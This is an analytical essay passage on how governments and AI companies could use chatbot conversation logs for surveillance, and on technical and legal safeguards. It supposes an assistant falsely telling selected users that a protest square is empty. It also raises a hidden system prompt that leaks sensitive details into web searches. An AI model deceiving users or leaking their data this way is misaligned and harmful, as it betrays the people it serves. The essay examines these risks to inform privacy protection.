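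The evidence for this is mixed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran political persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that chatbots could change opinions. How developers trained and prompted a model mattered more than whether it tailored its arguments to the person, which is evidence against the idea that persuasion depends mainly on an intimate profile. But participants had only short conversations with a chatbot they had no special reason to trust, so the results tell us little about an assistant that somebody has confided in for five years.

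An assistant could also steer people without changing their opinions. In Granovetter's model, people decide whether to join a protest based on how many others have joined, and many people now ask an assistant for that information. Suppose a person with threshold 1, who would join once one other person had, asks whether anyone is protesting in the square. If his assistant falsely tells him that the square is empty, he stays home without the police having to visit him. Everybody else could get an accurate answer, so journalists who tested the assistant would find nothing wrong.

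No one has documented an assistant misleading selected users in this way, but the capabilities needed to do it already exist separately. Sberbank changed GigaChat's recommended news sources within about a day, apparently for everyone, and VK can switch features in Max for a single account.

### What the company gains

An AI company already has the logs, the model and its users' daily attention, without any government involvement. Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, lists such companies among the possible threats. He ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He argues that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy is illegal. But he thinks they could use their products to manipulate their users.

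The company can also gain power over the government. Officials, legislators and judges use commercial assistants too, and a company that knew which senators were ill, in debt or undecided about an AI bill would have a large advantage in lobbying, even without threatening anybody. Ordinary commercial secrecy would make this hard to discover, though an employee might expose it, and a company with rivals would then lose many customers.

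Individual employees may be a more immediate problem than company policy. US prosecutors allege that in 2015 a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of dissidents. Neither Twitter's managers nor a court had approved this. An employee who did the same at an AI company could give a foreign government far more revealing material.

A partnership between a state and an AI company is probably the most worrying arrangement, because each has what the other lacks. The state can offer contracts, a police force and protection from prosecution, much as Forrestal offered the telegraph companies protection in 1947, while the company can offer data and skill. The Decoder reports that some critics of Amodei's essay accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership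 with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency track migrants. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. These criticisms are a reason to check Amodei's motives, but they hardly weaken his point about companies and governments and, if anything, illustrate it.

### Why AI may change less than this

Autocracies have lasted for decades without AI surveillance. The Soviet Union survived for about seventy years, and North Korea's ruling family has been in power since 1948. Both relied on fear, control of jobs and food, and closed borders. East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history, but its government still fell after the 1989 protests in Leipzig. Regimes often fall because they lose a war, run out of money, or have no agreed successor when a leader dies, and reading people's chats solves none of these problems.

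I find this persuasive for states like North Korea, where AI could add little to existing surveillance. It is less reassuring for countries that could never afford a Stasi or whose citizens would not have tolerated one. For a few million dollars a year, their governments could use AI to learn much of what a Stasi would have, without recruiting informers.

Data can also mislead the people who rely on it. Frightened citizens lie, and officials have reasons to pass on what the leader wants to hear. A model adds its own mistakes, which look more objective than an informer's gossip. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its maker tested it. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital eventually finds out which patients had sepsis, but a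 security agency that arrests people before they act never learns whether they would have acted, so it could go on trusting a useless system for years. Relying on such a system might bring a ruler down, but people would be imprisoned in the meantime.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a broader reply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations, more than the technology, will determine how fast its effects arrive. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform.

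This argument is about AI in general, but it fits surveillance well. To use conversation logs against its critics, an agency would need a legal basis or a willing company, a way to join the logs to its own databases, staff who trusted the results, and superiors prepared to act on them. Each of these takes time and gives somebody a chance to object. Google's lawyers, a sceptical judge in San Jose and the US Congress all cut back government programmes or demands.

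But institutions also slow down oversight. SHAMROCK ran for three decades before the Senate examined it. Hospitals adopt new software slowly partly because they fear harming patients, and an agency that doesn't mind harming innocent people has less reason to wait. The reply is therefore strongest in countries with independent courts and weakest where the law already gives the security services access.

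Citizens and watchdogs can use AI too. A small newsroom can now search millions of leaked documents or government contracts, which used to take a large team months, and security researchers can use AI to examine a suspicious app. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Amodei doubts that this will be enough. He thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, and he expects that people in autocracies won't have it.

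Even if an opposition group ran the same AI models as the secret police, it would have only its own conversations to read. The government would still have the advantage, because it would have access to logs of other people's conversations with AI assistants and the power to arrest people.

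## Deletion, on-device models and confidential computing as safeguards

The government's advantage depends on what AI companies keep and can read. Engineers can build an assistant whose provider would have very little to hand over if a court or security service ordered it to, and what a provider could hand over is a good basis for comparing designs. OpenAI could hand over almost all of an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

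### Keeping less

The simplest safeguard is to delete chats sooner. A provider that erased every chat after a day could hand over only the last day's chats, just as Google can't answer a geofence warrant without location records. But the provider would still process each message in readable form, so a court could order it to start saving them, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

Zero-retention contracts cut the time a provider stores conversations to almost nothing. In *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it won't keep prompts or replies after processing a request, except for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. If investigators brought a warrant for last month's prompts, OpenAI could produce little beyond account and billing records. But the customer may have kept everything, so investigators could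 go to the customer instead. Someone who uses a clinic's chatbot usually can't tell whether the clinic saves the conversations.

Outsiders also cannot verify a provider's claims about what data it keeps. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that an update to an ordinary AI service could accidentally start logging sensitive data, and no outside researcher could detect it. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both in public disputes over what customer data their systems had accessed and retained.

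### Encrypting the history

Companies have long encrypted stored data, but if the provider holds the key, the encryption protects the data only if someone steals the disk. If the key exists only on the user's device, the provider can hand over nothing but scrambled text. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, encrypts conversations with such a key, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*.

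Encrypting the history doesn't by itself protect the conversation in progress. Signal just relays messages between people who hold the keys, but a chatbot company is usually one end of the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) made this point and added that features such as long-term memory need access to the data. A phone could store the memories itself and send the relevant ones with each prompt, but the server would still have to read them.

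### Models on the user's own device

If someone runs a model on their own laptop, the company that made the model may never learn that they asked it anything, in which case it would have nothing to hand over. Apple argues that keeping data only on users' devices also leaves attackers no central store to break into. An agency that wanted to read everyone's conversations would have to get into millions of laptops and phones, which would cost far more than running a language model over one company's logs.

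The laptop would still hold his conversations, and police who had his password could read them. The app around the model could also upload a backup, even though the model runs locally.

The main drawback of on-device models is that phones and laptops can't run the largest ones. Apple uses its servers for requests that need complex reasoning, and a man frightened by a lump may well choose a better answer over a more private one. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device, but they question whether protected hardware on a company's servers solves the problem.

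### One prompt through a sealed server

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts part of its memory and prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and its administrators from reading it. The model still processes plain text, but only inside this protected area. *πCreds* (2026), a paper that builds on the technique, reports that many language models run almost as fast this way as they do without the protection.

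Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced the best-known example, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026. It lets people talk to Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, and it runs on a system called Private Processing that Meta first built to summarise WhatsApp messages. Suppose the man asks it about his lump. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical document that the company last updated in October 2026, sets out roughly these steps:

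1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose. This keeps strangers out without telling Meta who is asking.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. Fastly can see his IP address but can't read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the address. Meta therefore can't easily pick out his requests and send them to a machine it has tampered with.
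3. The server replies with a remote attestation, which contains a fingerprint of the software it is running and a signature from its processor. It must also contain a random number that the phone has just chosen, so an impostor can't reuse an old attestation.
4. The phone checks that the fingerprint appears in a log of approved software kept by a third company, Cloudflare. If it doesn't, the phone sends nothing. This stops Meta from secretly running an altered version.
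5. The phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the sealed area hold, so neither Fastly nor Meta's network staff can read it.
6. The model reads the question and writes an answer inside the sealed area. Someone who has hacked the rest of the server can't see either.
7. The server encrypts the answer, sends it back and keeps no copy. When the man asks a second question, his phone sends the earlier messages again. A later warrant would find no stored conversation.

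If a court demanded the chat the next morning, Meta would not have the text, but it could supply his phone number and other account details. It could probably also say that he had used Incognito Chat, because WhatsApp can see that a user opened it, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

The design also makes it hard to target one person. VK could tamper with a single Max account, but to tamper with only the man's chat on its servers, Meta would have to defeat the relay and the credentials, or compromise the system for everybody.

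### How the main systems differ

The table compares Meta's system with those of Apple, Google and Confer.

| System | Used for | Who checks the server's software | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | The user's device | Every production release |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp summaries, writing suggestions and Incognito Chat | The user's device | Code, for eligible researchers; only fingerprints of models and system prompts |
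| Google's Private AI Compute | AI features on Pixel phones | Google's own authorisation system | Fingerprints of the software, as of November 2025 |
| Confer | Its own chatbot | Users with the technical skill can check it | Open-source code |

Apple set the pattern in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Its servers lack the remote-control tools administrators normally use to look inside a machine, and can send out only a few approved kinds of log and measurement. *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, judged the design far better than many existing ones, but cautioned that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it used the system to answer requests and not to train models.

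In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips instead of Apple's. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that a public ledger lists every Google machine in the system. Early users had fewer protections because Apple planned to phase in the full set over a summer preview. A government that wanted access to the machines could now approach Google as well as Apple, though Google couldn't approve new software for them on its own.

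The most revealing published audit is of Meta's system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems found before launch, eight of them serious. Some would have let an insider at Meta change how a server behaved without changing its fingerprint, so phones would still have accepted it as genuine. Another would have let someone who broke into a server once impersonate it indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The audit is reassuring about the problems it found, but it also shows that a system can leak data even when its design looks sound.

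Google's design requires more trust in the company than Apple's or Meta's, in which the phone checks the attestation itself. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report on their 100-person-day review of Google's system, which Google paid the security company NCC Group to carry out. In the version they reviewed, the phone trusted a key that Google held, and a central Google system decided which servers could use it. They concluded that a rogue employee would find it very hard to extract anyone's data, but that Google could expose it if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". This matters for state surveillance because a court order applies to the whole organisation. Google said that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

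Anderson and colleagues thought Google unavoidably had this power because it also builds the chips. Mathematicians have invented ways to compute on data without decrypting it, but running a modern AI model this way would take millions to billions of times more computation than these methods can practically handle, so for now every design requires trusting the hardware's maker.

Small services can be more open than the big companies and still get less professional scrutiny. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that sells only confidential AI processing. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, a security researcher, missed a flaw that would have let an insider read the assistant's answers. Confer may get closer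 attention because Marlinspike said in March 2026 that he would build its privacy technology into Meta AI (quoted in Muffett, *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*).

The largest chatbot still runs without confidential computing for ordinary users. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing confidential processing, and that Anthropic has published a technical paper on the subject. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, gave about a 70 per cent chance that both companies would launch such a system by mid-2027.

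### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the processors that these systems rely on, but mostly with access that an ordinary hacker lacks. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, works on recent Intel and AMD server chips and also undermines attestations from NVIDIA's AI chips, but the attacker needs physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek. DDRop, from September 2026, requires control of the server and an extra device attached to its memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Intel and AMD have said in response to attacks like TEE.fail that they don't design these products to resist someone with physical access.

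*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that customers of confidential computing have to trust the cloud operator to guard the machines. That may satisfy a bank worried about hackers, but it helps much less against a state. The operator is the company that would receive a government order, and in some countries security officers could walk into the data centre.

Apple photographs the parts of each of its servers in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also tries to limit the damage if a server is compromised. Only a small group of servers can decrypt each request, and Apple's system chooses them without knowing who the user is. An agency that cracked one server could therefore read only a small, more or less random share of requests. That would be a poor way to follow one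 suspect, though the sample might still help the agency learn what the public was thinking.

Remote attestation itself also has a weakness, because it proves which software a server is running but not where the server is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user's device noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the systems affected. Meta logs the identities of its authorised servers, which should make it harder for an outsider to substitute their own machine but wouldn't stop Meta from authorising a compromised one.

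### What leaves the sealed area

Even with a perfect server, phone companies can see that someone is using WhatsApp, and the provider knows who has an account. The relay and credentials are supposed to stop Meta from connecting an account to a request, but Trail of Bits' audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists two ways in which changing encryption keys could have revealed who was making a request. Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of messages through Google's relay might identify users under certain conditions. Google replied that the system's large number of users makes such matching difficult.

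The assistant can also send information out. If the man asks Incognito Chat about new treatments, the model may write a web search, which goes in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta doesn't attach his identity to the search, shows him the exact words, and lets him turn web search off. It also limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, but the 500 characters this allows could easily include his town, age and symptoms.

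An agent that books appointments or answers email has to reveal much more than a private conversation does, because the clinic and the email provider need to know who the user is. They keep their own records, and a government can demand those without approaching Meta. Confidential computing therefore protects a private conversation much better than it protects a task that involves other companies.

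Finally, the text is readable on the user's phone. Spyware can capture it there, and so can an officer who makes the owner unlock the screen. Incognito messages disappear by default, which limits what a later search of the phone would find. But WhatsApp also lets users save a report of what they sent to Private Processing, so they can check Meta's claims. Reporting is off by default, and a person at risk of arrest should probably leave it off.

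### Ordering a company to change its software

A government that can't get data from a company can try to make the company change its product. The FBI tried this in 2016, after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple had already handed over the backups of one attacker's iPhone that it held on its servers, but the latest was more than a month old. The phone was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode as many times as it liked. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need.

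Apple estimated that six to ten engineers could write the software in two to four weeks, but it refused. It argued that no court could make a company write software to defeat its own security, and that many more requests would follow. The government withdrew in March 2016 after paying an outside firm to unlock the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the question. A magistrate judge in New York had rejected a similar demand in a drug case a few weeks earlier.

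The British government went further in January 2025 and secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that users had encrypted with keys held only on their own devices. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows such orders and forbids companies to reveal them, but *The Washington Post* reported this one in February. Apple stopped offering the optional encryption, called Advanced Data Protection, to new users in Britain instead of building a way in. This left it able to read their backups and hand them over. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but that autumn the press reported a new order limited to British users.

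A state can therefore get much of what it wants without a secret back door if it makes a safeguard too troublesome for companies to offer. Companies also withdraw safeguards for their own reasons. *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Meta planned to stop supporting end-to-end encrypted messages on Instagram on 8 May 2026. Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May.

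Public software logs make a secret order harder to carry out. If a government ordered Meta to make its servers copy every conversation about a banned party, phones would reject the altered software unless Meta added it to Cloudflare's log, where researchers could see that something new was running. At first, though, they would see only the software's fingerprint. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software itself, and Meta sometimes takes about as long when a release contains unannounced security fixes. The altered version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it, and they would still have to notice a few suspicious lines of code.

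Outsiders also can't read everything the log covers, because Meta keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their fingerprints. A private instruction could in principle tell the model to put sensitive details into its web searches, although the user could see those searches. Nobody has reported this happening.

Ordering a change to the app on the phone might be easier. The app handles the man's question before encrypting it, so an update could copy the text or skip the check against the log. Security researchers examine popular apps closely and would probably catch a change sent to everyone, but an update sent to a few people would be much harder to find. The FBI made a similar request in 2016, for special software to run on one phone.

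### What happens to safety reports

A provider that can't read conversations can't report one that involves child abuse or a planned attack. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's staff were able to read the killer's conversations and argue about whether to warn the police. They couldn't have read them if the killer had used a service like Incognito Chat. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis) welcomes Meta's design but observes that it reopens the long debate over encryption in a setting where the provider is one side of the conversation.

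In one respect, the problem is worse than with encrypted messaging. Someone who receives a threat on Signal can show it to the police, but when a person describes a plan only to a chatbot, no other human sees it. Unlike a messaging app, though, a chatbot can refuse to help.

Some systems already run safety software inside the sealed area. Google's checks whether the assistant's answer complies with the company's policies. Meta has designed Private Processing to hide even the amount of data sent to any model it uses to classify what people write, so that nobody can guess the result. Software like this could block instructions for making a weapon or give a suicidal person a helpline number, but it couldn't send anyone to the person's house.

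OpenAI is trying a compromise called Private Safety Processing for businesses with zero-retention contracts. Automated software looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related requests, because some dangers can't be seen in any single request. *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in zero data retention for its AI* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes a diagram in which the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer can then choose to share the content.

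Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when the customer is a company and the suspect is one of its employees or users. It wouldn't work for an individual planning a murder, because he would receive the alert himself. A government could also demand the bare alert. A record that an account triggered a "serious violence" warning might be enough for a search warrant, and OpenAI couldn't check whether the user was a novelist.

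For consumer chatbots, engineers could let the sealed software release a conversation to a human reviewer if it detected an immediate threat to life. Publishing the code would show outsiders more about when this could happen than they know about OpenAI's current criteria. But language models make many of these judgments, and outsiders can't easily tell from the surrounding code what a model will flag. Once the release mechanism existed, a government could also order the company to add new grounds for using it.

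Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced a plan for iPhones to check photographs for known child-abuse images before uploading them to its servers. More than 90 rights groups protested, partly because governments could demand that Apple search for political images too. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but it dropped the plan in December 2022 and later made much the same argument against scanning. A chatbot's safety model would probably make more mistakes than Apple's system, because it has to interpret new text rather than look only for copies of images already in a database.

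## Legal and contractual safeguards

When a company can read its users' conversations, only law, contracts and its own willingness to refuse can limit what it hands over. Sealed servers also need legal protection, because a government can order a company to change them. Most of the protections proposed for chatbot users in the United States are still bills or ideas. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

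| Safeguard | Route it would narrow | Who could get round it | US status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for prompts and replies | Demands for content with only a subpoena or lesser court order | State and local police, under the main bill; officers with the user's unlocked phone | Bill |
| Ban or strict limits on reverse searches | Reverse prompt warrants | Intelligence agencies, which work under other laws | Proposal |
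| Notice to users and limits on gag orders | None directly, but users could contest demands | Agencies that buy data, or persuade a judge to extend the secrecy | Bill; some companies promise notice |
| Fuller transparency reports | None directly, but the public could spot bulk searches | Companies that publish only totals | Voluntary; a bill would allow more detail on intelligence orders |
| Ban on buying personal data | Purchases from data brokers | State and local police | Bill |
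| AI privilege | Use of conversations as evidence | Agencies that never take a case to court | Proposal |

### A warrant rule for prompts and replies

Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced the broadest bill in March 2026. It would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant for Americans' "search and chatbot records", according to the office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor of the House version.

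This would give the man with the lump in his neck a legal right where he now relies on a company's policy. His protection would depend less on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, or whether judges extend *Chatrie* from locations to prompts. The FBI could no longer use a subpoena to get his words from xAI, whose policy seems to leave that possibility open.

However, the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) limits its changes to the law on stored data to federal departments and agencies, so they would not bind a sheriff or a city police force. Local officers would need a warrant only where the courts or the company insisted on one. congress.wiki listed no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced.

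### Reverse searches and secrecy

Requiring a warrant wouldn't by itself stop the police from using a reverse warrant to ask OpenAI for everyone who typed a certain question. None of the section headings in Wyden's bill mentions reverse searches. State legislators in New York proposed a ban on reverse location and keyword searches in 2020, but a ban that covers only search engines might miss AI assistants. A safer ban would cover any order that doesn't name a person or account.

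A total ban would also have prevented the Sherlock Holmes warrant, which even critics of reverse searches thought was reasonable. A better rule might allow a search only if the description almost certainly fits only one account, which would rule out most speculative searches.

Secrecy makes any such rule hard to enforce. According to Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2026), no law requires anyone to tell people that the government has obtained their emails or browsing records, and courts typically seal the orders indefinitely. Wyden's separate Government Surveillance Transparency Act would require notice. Notice matters most for people whom prosecutors never charge, since a defendant may learn about the search at trial. After a reverse search, the police could reasonably notify everyone whose conversations an officer read, but not everyone whose account the software checked.

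Transparency reports would be more useful if they counted the accounts that software searched separately from the accounts that officers saw. Companies could publish these counts for most ordinary warrants without a new law. They may report intelligence orders only in broad ranges, but one section of Wyden's main bill would allow more detailed figures.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

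The data-broker gap exists because the Stored Communications Act mainly restrains service providers. The Act stops a covered provider from volunteering a customer's records to the government, but lets it give non-content records to a private company, including a data broker. The Act doesn't cover brokers, so the broker can then sell the records to the FBI without a judge reviewing the request. Agencies have defended such purchases by arguing that they aren't forcing anyone to hand over data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought.

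The Act protects content better, since a covered provider generally can't disclose it to anyone without the user's consent. The outside apps that users connect to an assistant remain a weak point. All five providers that Christakis examined in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* promise in some form not to sell user data. He considers these promises genuine but finds that the companies disclose too little about what they share with contractors.

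The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close much of this gap. The House passed a version 219–199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Wyden's bill now includes it as a ban on purchases by federal law enforcement and has a separate section on intelligence agencies. Demand Progress (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, says it would stop the government from buying Americans' private calls, texts and emails.

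Opponents of a ban on government purchases of personal data can fairly ask why the FBI shouldn't buy what any advertiser can. One answer is that the FBI can arrest people. But a ban would leave the data on sale to foreign governments, whose agents could buy it through a front company. Only a limit on selling the data would address that gap.

### Section 702 after it lapsed

Section 702, the law behind PRISM, was due to expire in April 2026. Congress postponed the date, but the law lapsed on 12 June. Both chambers tried and failed to extend it that week, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and that Democratic support for the law had collapsed.

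Collection under FISA Section 702 didn't stop when the law lapsed. Orders and directives issued before the lapse stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and a company that disobeys one can still face contempt proceedings. The FISA court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

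After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Applying for all of them within a year would mean about 960 applications a day, so the government would have to drop most of them or find another legal basis. Two senior Republican senators have already suggested drafting an executive order in case one is needed.

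Supporters want Congress to restore the law before Democrats take control in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach the law to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge next year. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

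#### What it means for AI companies

If NSA analysts wanted to know what an engineer in Karachi was working on, Section 702 would let them get his ChatGPT conversations without a judge approving him as a target, provided that the law covers OpenAI. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a covered company to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which seems to include every large AI company. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that the change reached "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

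The Justice Department (2024) promised to use the wider definition only for one kind of technology company, which it described in a classified appendix. That promise came from the previous administration, and a later one could drop it. Wyden's bill would repeal the wider definition, and another Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow it.

The FBI can search the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant, and the main argument in Congress is over reformers' proposal to require one. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, though Goitein argues that the true number may be much higher because the bureau failed to track them all. The government has consistently opposed a warrant requirement, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. Officials say that more than 60 per cent of the President's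 daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

Requiring a warrant for these searches would protect Americans' emails much more than their chats. An American's email ends up in the database if it was exchanged with a foreign target, but an American's chat with ChatGPT involves no foreigner. Foreigners abroad would gain nothing, because the warrant would protect only Americans and, in Wyden's bill, people in the United States. For AI users, the definition of a covered company probably matters more than a warrant requirement.

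### An AI privilege

Sam Altman began calling for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to save deleted chats. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. Many people tell ChatGPT what they would tell a therapist, but only conversations with the therapist are legally privileged. *AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion piece in *The Hill*, calls for a related protection, a "HIPAA for chatbots", named after the US medical privacy law.

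A legal privilege lets someone keep a relevant conversation out of court even if a judge would otherwise order its disclosure. HIPAA, by contrast, restricts what doctors and hospitals may reveal, but the police can still get medical records with a warrant or court order. A similar law for chatbots would therefore protect users mainly against the sale or casual disclosure of their conversations, and much less against a determined prosecutor.

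Federal courts can create new privileges. In 1996 the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy, in a case about a police officer who had seen a therapist after shooting a man. The justices noted that every state already had some form of that privilege, so supporters of an AI privilege would probably have to persuade state legislatures first.

The main objection to a legal privilege for AI conversations is that a therapist has training, a licence and a duty to keep secrets, whereas an AI company may read conversations, train on them and report users to the police. A privilege usually requires confidentiality, so OpenAI would have to give up some of these practices to make its case convincing. The privilege would also have to exclude some conversations. Few people would want it to cover a request for a pasta recipe, and lawyer-client privilege doesn't cover advice on committing a crime,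 so a similar exception would probably exclude many of the chats that police want.

Altman also stood to benefit from the idea. A broad privilege could have kept the newspapers from seeing how often ChatGPT copied their articles, and might have kept the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations from the families suing OpenAI. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the privilege to the user alone and making an exception for lawsuits over the company's own conduct.

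Even a well-drafted privilege would do little to prevent profiling, because an official can use people's chats to compile a list of critics who are in debt without presenting those chats in court.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit governments by contract. The biggest test so far concerned government use of Claude to analyse data, not government access to what the public tells Claude. The facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are mostly undisputed.

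US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

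Dario Amodei argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, it may well be lawful to buy records of millions of Americans and have a model search them. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the uses Anthropic prohibits, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends that position, arguing that the military can't depend on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

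#### The sanctions and the lawsuits

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In March the Defense Department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

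Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could use a back door to access Claude after delivery. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

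The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing.

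#### OpenAI's agreement

The government turned to OpenAI on the day it dropped Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, but the company said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Critics replied that a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little if buying Americans' data is lawful. Within days, OpenAI announced additional wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Because of the word "intentional", the ban does not clearly cover Americans' messages that an agency collects while monitoring foreigners.

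Anthropic's restrictions had a similar gap. Restore the Fourth, a privacy group, complained that the company seemed willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA, which includes the communications of Americans in contact with foreign targets.

#### Can a supplier's terms bind a state?

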